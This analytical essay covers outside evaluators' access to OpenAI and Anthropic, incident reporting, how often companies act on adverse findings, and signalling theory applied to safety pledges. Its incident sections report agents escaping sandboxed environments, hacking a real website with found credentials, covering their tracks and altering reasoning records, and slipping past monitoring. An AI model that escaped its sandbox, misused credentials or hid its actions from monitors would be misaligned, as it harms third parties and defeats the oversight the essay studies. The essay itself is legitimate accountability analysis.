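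METR's assignment at OpenAI is the most promising of the four for finding unexpected problems. It covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to a further assessment of the company's monitoring.

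Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role is closer to contract work, since OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve their own models. That could make the models safer without giving outsiders much evidence about them. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but a company that recently discussed a sale with OpenAI is an awkward choice to assess it independently.

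Transluce's terms contain the most consequential limit on publication. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models, even though embedded evaluators are meant to cover them. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This provides a check on OpenAI if the committee acts on the findings, but outsiders would have to trust the committee as well as the company.

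Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, so OpenAI could not use its silence to imply that it had nothing to report.

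### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics argue that these agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

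Evaluators limited to the approved list could miss problems even if OpenAI compiles it in good faith. Suppose five employees know about a flaw, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. An evaluator who talks to all five has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If only one of them is on the list, the chance falls to 50%. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, which helps when they know whom to ask for.

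OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Developers also have a security reason to be cautious, because each outside organisation with access gives attackers another target. According to METR, attackers stole one of its keys for accessing public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

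Those reasons can justify starting small, but the pilot still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with limited access. Accepting was probably sensible, since Apollo would have seen less by refusing, and it kept the right to explain the limits publicly. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

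When OpenAI announced the agreements, it presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the Accord plausible but thinks the omission may mean OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger commitment. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

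Anthropic has come closer to its pledge on access, but METR's position depends on Anthropic's goodwill because, as Gyges points out, the company can withdraw whatever authority it has given. The same is true at OpenAI. Neither company has yet shown how it would treat an evaluator whose report did it serious commercial damage.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so how a company treats employees who talk affects what evaluators can find. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company said, according to the Associated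 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

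An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies to decide who is right, and the two accounts could both be partly right. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it in a way that discourages staff from helping an evaluator. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about five weeks later, which is evidence against the idea that it wanted to shut METR out. It is weaker evidence against the narrower suspicion that OpenAI wants contact with evaluators to run through channels it controls, such as the approved lists and formal attestations in Apollo's agreement.

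The effect on evaluators depends on what other employees believe about the case. In the earlier example, an evaluator who could talk to all five employees had a 97% chance of hearing about the flaw. If fear of dismissal reduces each employee's chance of mentioning it from 50% to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 41%. This would happen even if OpenAI had fired the three for good reasons, unless the remaining staff knew the reasons. A clear written rule on what employees may tell evaluators would reduce the damage and also protect the company from real leaks.

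### Incident reports

Developers have also started to publish accounts of their models' misbehaviour. OpenAI disclosed its six September incidents under a standing framework. Such a framework can be more informative than occasional disclosures if it specifies in advance which incidents the company will report. Otherwise the company can still choose cases that make it look candid without doing it much harm.

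OpenAI has described another case, in which testers told its models that they had no internet access and instructed them to find hidden information in a simulated environment. A configuration mistake gave the models access anyway, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. One model attacked the real site through a basic security flaw, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site, according to an investigation by the security company Irregular.

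OpenAI emphasised that the model had not escaped through any sophisticated method, but its account is detailed enough for readers to form their own view. One reader may see an ordinary configuration error, while another may worry more that the model kept going after it had obtained real credentials. Readers could not have made these judgements if OpenAI had said only that an incident had occurred and that the risk was low.

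Incidents that harm another company are also harder to conceal, because the victim may notice and can contradict the developer's account. When misbehaviour stays inside the developer, there is no outside victim to do this, so the public depends on the developer's monitoring to detect an incident and on its willingness to report it.

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how many incidents a developer detects. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year and publish every one they detect. The first detects 80% of them and reports eight. The second detects 20% and reports two. A customer who compares the reports will prefer the second developer, although its models are no safer and it knows much less about them. If the second developer improves its monitoring to match the first, its reported incidents will rise from two to eight.

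Readers therefore need evidence about how well the monitoring works. Gioino writes that OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests give readers some idea of how many incidents the reports might be missing, but they don't show how often models have used the vulnerabilities.

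Monitoring may also get harder as models become better at hiding what they do. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter records of their reasoning. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the records as "super, super unreliable". METR has argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as they would critical security systems.

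OpenAI has also published more about ordinary progress, including data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time, which Mowshowitz welcomed. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so the data can help outsiders judge how fast the models are improving.

### How companies respond to adverse findings

An evaluator can have good access and publish freely without changing what a developer does. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often companies act on outside findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

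Most of those findings did not call for a response. For example, when Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*).

Casper and colleagues therefore narrowed the set to 211 findings that were adverse, came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Using the companies' frameworks was sensible because it makes it harder for a company to object that the researchers invented their own idea of danger. Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

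They then looked for a public response by the company to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By this standard, 154 findings (86%) had no response.

A fix counts as no response if the company made it quietly or announced it without linking it to the evaluator's work. The 86% is therefore the share of findings with no response that the public can connect to them, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower. Some quiet fixes are reasonable, since details can help attackers.

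Companies would have acted on more than half of the 179 findings only if they had quietly fixed at least 65 of the 154 that appear unanswered, or about 42%. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they did. The coding also required judgment about whether a mitigation was specific and proportionate, but moderate errors there would still leave most findings without a response. If one in ten of the findings coded as unanswered had in fact received an adequate response, the share without one would fall from 86% to about 78%.

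The method could also make companies look better than they deserve, because its definition of a response requires a documented mitigation but not confirmation that it worked. A developer could announce a new safeguard in reply to a finding and have it counted as a response, even if the underlying problem remained.

Governments also rarely responded. Casper and colleagues documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. They compared evaluation organisations with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal arrangements for responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up.

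Better access alone would not supply these arrangements. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, but the terms Transluce published do not require OpenAI to answer its findings. A simple public register would help. The company would record each adverse finding, along with what it did in response and when, or why it chose to do nothing. Sensitive details could stay private, but readers would still learn whether the company had answered a finding. Companies would also get credit for fixes they now make without publicity.

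### Acting together

Companies may hold back from openness that could hurt their business if their rivals do not follow, which makes a shared arrangement attractive. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment.

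Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Separate agreements leave this problem in place. A common body could solve it by requiring every developer to take the same tests under the same conditions. Customers could then compare the results, and a developer couldn't choose the evaluator most likely to approve its model. But the companies would be designing the body that judges them, so its value would depend on whether it could publish a failure and stop a release over the developer's objection.

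Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. She listed measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. Results that Casper and colleagues published two months later support her point about the duty to fix deficiencies.

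OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators, even though the company's own programme falls short of its chief executive's pledge. One possible explanation is that a company can lose customers if outside access exposes its problems while its rivals stay closed, whereas a law would expose all of them together. Supporting a bill also carries little risk until the bill has a real chance of passing, so OpenAI's position will be more informative if it holds once lawmakers begin to settle the details.

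Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

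Shared alerts could be useful, because one developer's incident may prompt others to check their own records, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack. But alerts between companies and governments may not reach the public. The promise on testing is weaker still, because "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outside testing is needed, so outsiders could not easily show that a company had broken the promise.

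### Companies that have opened up less

Meta has used outside evaluators in the more traditional way, to test a model. Apollo Research assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026, in the same series of evaluations as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test gives customers some independent evidence about a model, but it can't show how a company monitors its internal systems.

Google's most visible contribution has been Hassabis's proposal for a standards body. He says rapid progress requires a new approach to testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Outsiders may eventually learn more from a shared body than they would from private agreements, but until it exists, the proposal gives them no new evidence about Google's own models.

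Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested in September that companies should test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have the expertise, and they have a stronger reason to look for faults than an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. But they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and they would learn a lot about a competitor's product. The scheme would probably need a neutral referee to check the results, which again raises the question of who chooses and pays the referee.

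Chinese developers publish little about safety, and Rubio-Licht doubts it will be easy to get them to cooperate with outside testing. The American government could require such testing but has also shown little interest. She writes that the Trump administration does not believe AI presents the kind of risks the industry is warning about.

A developer might stay out of the Paris Call because it has something to hide, prefers another arrangement or considers the text too vague to be worth signing, so a missing signature is not strong evidence of carelessness. Signing is also weak evidence of care when each company can decide what the promise requires. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data is better evidence, because it led to a finding about the company's speed-up that was less comfortable than Anthropic's own public account.

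## Signals that a careless developer would not send

Opening a company's records to outsiders can be good evidence of care because a careless company has more to fear from it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the general logic with an example about education. Employers can't see how productive an applicant is. Able workers produce 2 and others produce 1. Schooling adds nothing to productivity, but each unit of it costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1.

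Suppose employers pay 2 to people with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. That much schooling costs less able workers 1.5 and able workers 0.75, so only able workers go to school to earn the extra 1. Employers then find that educated workers are more productive, even though they learned nothing useful at school.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that admits outside evaluators. Suppose a month of open access costs any developer 10 in staff time and disruption. A careless developer also faces a 15% chance each month that the evaluators will publish a finding that costs it 100, so its expected monthly cost is 25. If being believed is worth 100, a careless developer gains from any period of access shorter than four months, and a careful one gains from any period shorter than ten. Listeners can therefore separate the two by asking for something in between:

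value of being believed ÷ careless developer's monthly cost < months of access < value of being believed ÷ careful developer's monthly cost

If being believed is worth 300 instead, the convincing range moves to between 12 and 30 months of access. Five months used to be enough, but it no longer proves anything, because a careless developer would now lose 125 by providing it and still come out 175 ahead.

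An expensive signal isn't informative if a careless developer would also send it. Suppose a careful developer donates 50 to a university's safety institute to win trust worth 100. A careless developer would pay the same 50 for the same trust, so listeners can't tell the two apart. Raising the donation to 90 doesn't help because both would still donate, and at 110 neither would.

An expense that is the same for careful and careless developers can distinguish them only if the careful developer gains more from being believed. If a careless developer expects customers to discover its carelessness quickly, their trust may be worth only 40 to it, so it would not make a donation of 50 to earn that trust. But customers are slow to discover carelessness about severe risks, so listeners can't assume that a careless developer has less to gain.

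Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but not necessarily to an honest one. For example, a developer that agrees to pay a large penalty for every incident it conceals pays nothing if it conceals none.

### Four ways to pay

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal that states can use to make threats believable. A state can sink costs, by spending money it won't get back whatever it does next, or tie its hands, by making it expensive to back down later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more by separating when the sender pays from whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. The sender pays reducible costs at once but can recover them by keeping its word.

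Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the table's example, a developer promises to monitor all its internal models and backs the promise with a signal that costs 40.

| Mechanism | Cost if it keeps the promise | Cost if it breaks the promise | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
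| Tying hands | 0 | 40, later | A public commitment to test models, made to people who would punish a breach |
| Sunk costs | 40, now | 40, now | A large new testing facility |
| Installment costs | 40, later | 40, later | Monitoring that adds to the computing bill every month |
| Reducible costs | 40 now, recovered later | 40, now | Research on making models easier to interpret, which repays its cost if the developer uses it to find faults |

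Sunk and installment costs are the same whether or not the developer keeps its promise, so they give it no new reason to keep it. They can only reveal what it already wanted. Tied hands and reducible costs make breaking the promise worse for the developer than keeping it. If the difference is 40 units, that is enough to stop a developer that would otherwise gain 30 by breaking the promise, but not one that would gain 60.

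OpenAI's monitoring of its riskiest work is close to an installment cost. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company has said it will not bill customers for the extra cost. But OpenAI could switch the monitoring off next year and save the money. Quek notes that when a sender can stop paying, installment costs may need support from tied hands, such as a contract that requires the payments.

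Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an invented country that threatened war over territory. The country's signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, people found the threat no more believable at a cost of 2 than at 0, but much more believable at 10. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 made the threat more believable.

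Participants judged threats of war between invented countries, which are very different from promises about AI safety. Still, they found a threat more credible when the country had spent a lot on it, even if the spending left the country just as free to back down. A careless developer with plenty of money could take advantage of that.

### The delayed release of Claude

One case in the CSET report, which later became part of a dispute at OpenAI, is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and his colleagues treated the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost. They thought the delay made its commitment to safety more credible because it showed the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause.

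They contrasted this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. Researchers interested in the model's risks received it well, but it was less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because it was overshadowed by the effects of ChatGPT's release four months earlier.

Toner was a member of OpenAI's board at the time. Altman reportedly told her the paper had harmed the company. In November 2023, she and three other directors fired him, though he soon returned. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that the situation reached a crisis point after the paper, but that the four had acted because they could no longer believe what Altman told them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

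A careless developer would have given up similar revenue by waiting but wouldn't have cared about setting off a race, so it would probably have been less willing to wait. But the sacrifice looks bigger in hindsight than it did then, because few people foresaw how popular chatbots would become. A company might also delay a product because it is unfinished or because computing power is short. Yoder describes a similar problem between states, where the state receiving a friendly gesture often can't tell which of the sender's aims motivated it.

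Anthropic held back a model again in April 2026. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, and that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for it but gave access only to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. TPI Media Group reported a mix of alarm and scepticism, and noted that promoting awe of its technology helps Anthropic's business. If holding back a model costs 50 in sales but brings publicity worth 60, a careless developer would do it as readily as a careful one. The partners could confirm how capable the model was, but not why Anthropic had restricted it.

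### When the stakes or the sender change

A signal that is convincing today may be weak evidence of how a developer will behave once its models are far more powerful. Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that feared this might attack first.

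A signal has to remain convincing after the sender has become much stronger, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large now may be trivial by then. They conclude that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited here, because an aggressive state would bear them, wait until it was dominant and then do as it liked.

Spence's condition can even reverse, because a careless developer may gain more from being trusted than a careful one. Suppose trust is worth 100 to any developer while it builds a dominant model, and a careless developer would gain another 500 by dropping its safeguards once it has one. The careless developer would then pay up to 600 to be trusted, while the careful one would pay only up to 100. If the signal costs both the same, the careless developer will match anything the careful one is willing to pay.

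Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change after the signal. Leaders leave, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. Suppose a signal proves that a developer is careful today, but each year a careful developer has a 20% chance of becoming permanently careless. After three years, the chance that it is still careful is 51%.

Critics think something like this happened at Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the charge that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the company then released models it described as doing so. Anyone who used the delay of the first Claude to predict the company's later releases would have been wrong, whether the leaders changed their minds or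 were misunderstood.

A penalty can keep up with rising stakes if it is a share of the company's value instead of a fixed sum. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, though they warn that the sum might still be too small. A developer's intentions can also change, so it has to keep renewing the signal. A developer that admits evaluators every quarter gives better evidence about its current leaders than one that admitted them once, two years ago.

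Inconclusive signals can also be useful. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt the United States will ever gain such an advantage, so a modest increase in trust could be enough to keep them from attacking. A regulator deciding how often to inspect a developer can likewise act on partial evidence.

### What differs between states and companies

A developer making a safety claim is like a state trying to reassure its neighbours, which Yoder considers harder than threatening them. A state that is willing to fight can often show it without giving up much. A peaceful state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to show that it is peaceful, so it may hesitate, and a hostile state that also holds back can then be mistaken for a peaceful one. Careful developers hesitate to admit evaluators for a similar reason, since doing so exposes their trade secrets as much as anyone else's.

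In other ways, companies are easier than states to hold to their word. Courts and regulators can fine a company or order it to stop, while no court can reliably punish a dominant state. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. But an AI company's customers and neighbours could be harmed if it breaks a safety promise, so they have more reason to object, provided they find out.

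Spending is a less reliable signal between companies than the theory might suggest. The CSET report warns that companies may view costs differently from governments and from companies in other industries and countries. A testing facility that would strain a small laboratory's budget is a minor expense for Google, so building one may show more about how wealthy a company is than how careful it is. Companies can also recover the cost of a signal by advertising it.

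### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent on a search task that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

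OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its paid service for programmers running during the pause, so it lost research time more than sales. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI also decided to begin a new run instead of restarting the affected one. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, a delay that could matter in a close race but is small compared with the value of leading it.

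A careless developer might well have paused training too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Any company in that position would worry about lawsuits and regulators, even if it cared little about safety.

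An outsider also has to consider the pause together with the escape that caused it. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of such an escape and a careless one 60%. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI is careful would lower it to 25% on hearing about the escape. If a careful developer would then pause 90% of the time and a careless one 45%, the pause would raise the chance to 40%. The pause is evidence of care, but the outsider would still be more doubtful than before the escape.

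OpenAI deserves some further credit for publishing the incident, since the operator of the chatbot might never have noticed. It also reported that its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. These times are evidence about how well the monitoring works, which a pause can't provide.

An earlier pause shows that a developer can be willing to stop training but restart before its controls are good enough. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks to improve its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause partly to the Hugging Face hack and partly to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the announcement "the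 case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. Kahn concludes from the September escape that the August improvements were insufficient.

The September pause would have been a stronger signal if an outside evaluator had decided when it could end. OpenAI set the condition for restarting and decided for itself when it had met that condition. A careful developer could expect to satisfy a competent evaluator fairly quickly, while a careless one would expect a much longer stop. The careless developer would therefore lose more by agreeing to pause on those terms, as Spence's test requires.

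### A billion dollars or a right to publish

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. By Spence's test, the size of that sum is weak evidence of Anthropic's care, because a billion dollars costs a careless developer just as much. Most of the spending is also still to come, and the companies "expect" to make it, so it resembles an installment cost that a sender can stop paying.

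Both companies may recover some of the money's value through ordinary business. Accenture can sell its experience in evaluating AI to other clients. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission doesn't change the incentives. A careless developer might be especially glad to spend a billion dollars on an evaluator that had other business with it.

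The access Anthropic gives Accenture's staff, and their freedom to report what they find, could distinguish it from a careless developer. In the earlier example, access cost the careless developer more only because evaluators might publish something damaging. If developers can block half of the damaging findings, the careless developer's expected cost falls from 25 a month to 17.5, and listeners have to ask for almost six months of access instead of four. If developers can block all of them, access costs both kinds of developer 10 a month, so listeners can't tell them apart however long the access lasts.

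Giving evaluators an unrestricted right to publish would be a strong signal, but an expensive one for careful developers. If it exposes trade secrets worth another 10 a month to either kind of developer, access costs the careful developer 20 a month and the careless one 35, and about three months of access is enough to tell them apart. But the careful developer then has to spend at least 57 to prove itself, compared with 40 when evaluators leave out trade secrets and publish everything else. It would also have to spend 57 if companies could block half of the damaging findings.

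A developer can most easily prove it is careful by accepting a rule that protects real secrets but never lets it remove a finding for being unfavourable. METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI both aim at something like this, though a careless company could misuse its say in what counts as secret.

### Why the most trusted may signal least

A developer with an excellent reputation may decide that it doesn't need to prove anything. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) studies signalling by three kinds of sender when the audience also has other, imperfect information about each. It finds that the middle kind may signal to distinguish itself from the worst, while the best does not signal, which the paper calls countersignalling. The best senders save the resources a signal would take and rely on the other information to distinguish them from the worst.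 Not signalling also shows confidence, which distinguishes them from the middle. In an experiment, people learned to countersignal.

Suppose customers value an excellent developer at 100, an adequate one at 80 and a careless one at nothing, and that excellent and careless developers are equally common. An audit costs an excellent or adequate developer 20 and a careless one 70. Customers also see public safety records, which are clean for 95% of excellent developers, 50% of adequate ones and 10% of careless ones.

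If customers expect only adequate developers to buy audits, they will pay 80 for an audited developer, about 90 for an unaudited one with a clean record and about 5 for an unaudited one with a bad record. An excellent developer then expects about 86 without an audit and 60 with one, so it doesn't buy one. An adequate developer expects 48 without and 60 with, so it does. A careless developer expects 14 without and 10 with, so it doesn't. These choices match what customers expected, so customers are right to treat an audit as a sign that a developer is adequate rather than excellent.

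In response to OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A confident developer might say this, but so might a careless one that wanted to keep training. But after its own models broke into outside systems, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports.

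Countersignalling works only when the audience has good information from other sources, and public records are poor evidence about severe AI risks. 北京商报 reports that two of the companies Anthropic's models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them. Suppose 85% of careless developers in the example had a clean record instead of 10%. Customers would pay only about 53 for an unaudited developer with a clean record. An excellent developer would expect about 51 without an audit and 60 with one, so it would buy the audit after all. An AI company that says its record makes outside checks unnecessary is relying on a record that careless companies can often match.

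Kurlat and Scheuer (2019), in *Signaling to Experts*, show that when some employers can judge applicants better than others, some able workers skip the signal and take jobs with the expert employers. A developer might similarly rely on a few large customers that run their own tests. Those customers would not need a public audit, but without one, everyone else would be unable to tell whether the developer was confident or careless.

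### What signalling wastes

In Spence's example, schooling produces only information about who is able. Autor explains in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that a free market can therefore supply too much information, because the information may be worth less than the signal costs.

Careful AI developers could fall into the same trap. Suppose being believed is worth 100, being taken for careless is worth nothing, and 80% of developers are careful. If nobody signals, every developer gets the average, 80. If careful developers prove themselves with slightly more than four months of access, they keep a little under 60 and careless ones get nothing, so both kinds are worse off. But a careful developer that stopped signalling alone would be taken for careless, because listeners expect the signal. When only half of developers are careful, signalling makes the careful ones better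 off, since they keep almost 60 instead of getting 50.

The waste grows with the value of being believed. When that value is 300, careful developers need over 12 months of access and spend at least 120 each instead of 40. The waste also grows when listeners ask for more access than they need. In the original example, a nine-month requirement would separate the two kinds of developer no better than a five-month one, but would cost each careful developer another 40.

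The example counts only what developers gain and lose. Outside access can also uncover faults that the developer then repairs, and customers can use the information to avoid careless companies. A donation to an unrelated cause has neither benefit. Holding back a safe model shows restraint, but people who could have used it lose the benefit. Developers can limit this loss by choosing signals that are useful in themselves, such as monitoring that catches misbehaving agents or letting outsiders test that monitoring.

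## Promises that hold when breaking them pays

A developer can sincerely promise to stop training at a danger threshold and still prefer to carry on when it reaches it. By then it has the trust that the promise earned, and it would lose customers and perhaps its lead by stopping. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and so plans not to build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, the government's best policy is to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the plan fails even though the government's aims never changed.

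In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people can make promises believable by giving up their freedom to change course. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep quiet once free. If the victim gives the kidnapper the means to blackmail him, the kidnapper can safely let him go. Schelling made a similar point about companies, writing that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", since few people would lend to a company they could not take to court.

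Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) describes how companies support their promises with hostages, which are assets they lose if they break their word. A good hostage is worth a lot to the company that gives it and little to whoever holds it, because a holder who values it may invent a breach to keep it.

As with reputation, a developer that cares only about its own gains and losses will keep its word if

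chance of a proven breach × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a developer would gain 10 this year by breaking a promise to pause. If outsiders have a 30% chance of proving the breach and the penalty is 100, the developer expects to lose 30, so it pauses. Three years later, it is close to building a dominant model and would gain 60 by breaking the promise. It will now break the promise unless the penalty rises above 200 or the chance of proof rises above 60%.

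Proving a breach can be much harder than noticing that training has continued. If outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing and, once they notice, only a 30% chance of showing that the model had crossed the threshold, they have a 27% chance of proving a breach.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund.

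The pledge had an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause could therefore release Anthropic from its pledge when it faced a careless rival, which is when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

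Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports in the policy's version history that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published both changes, but each relaxed a requirement that it had just missed or was about to face.

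Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

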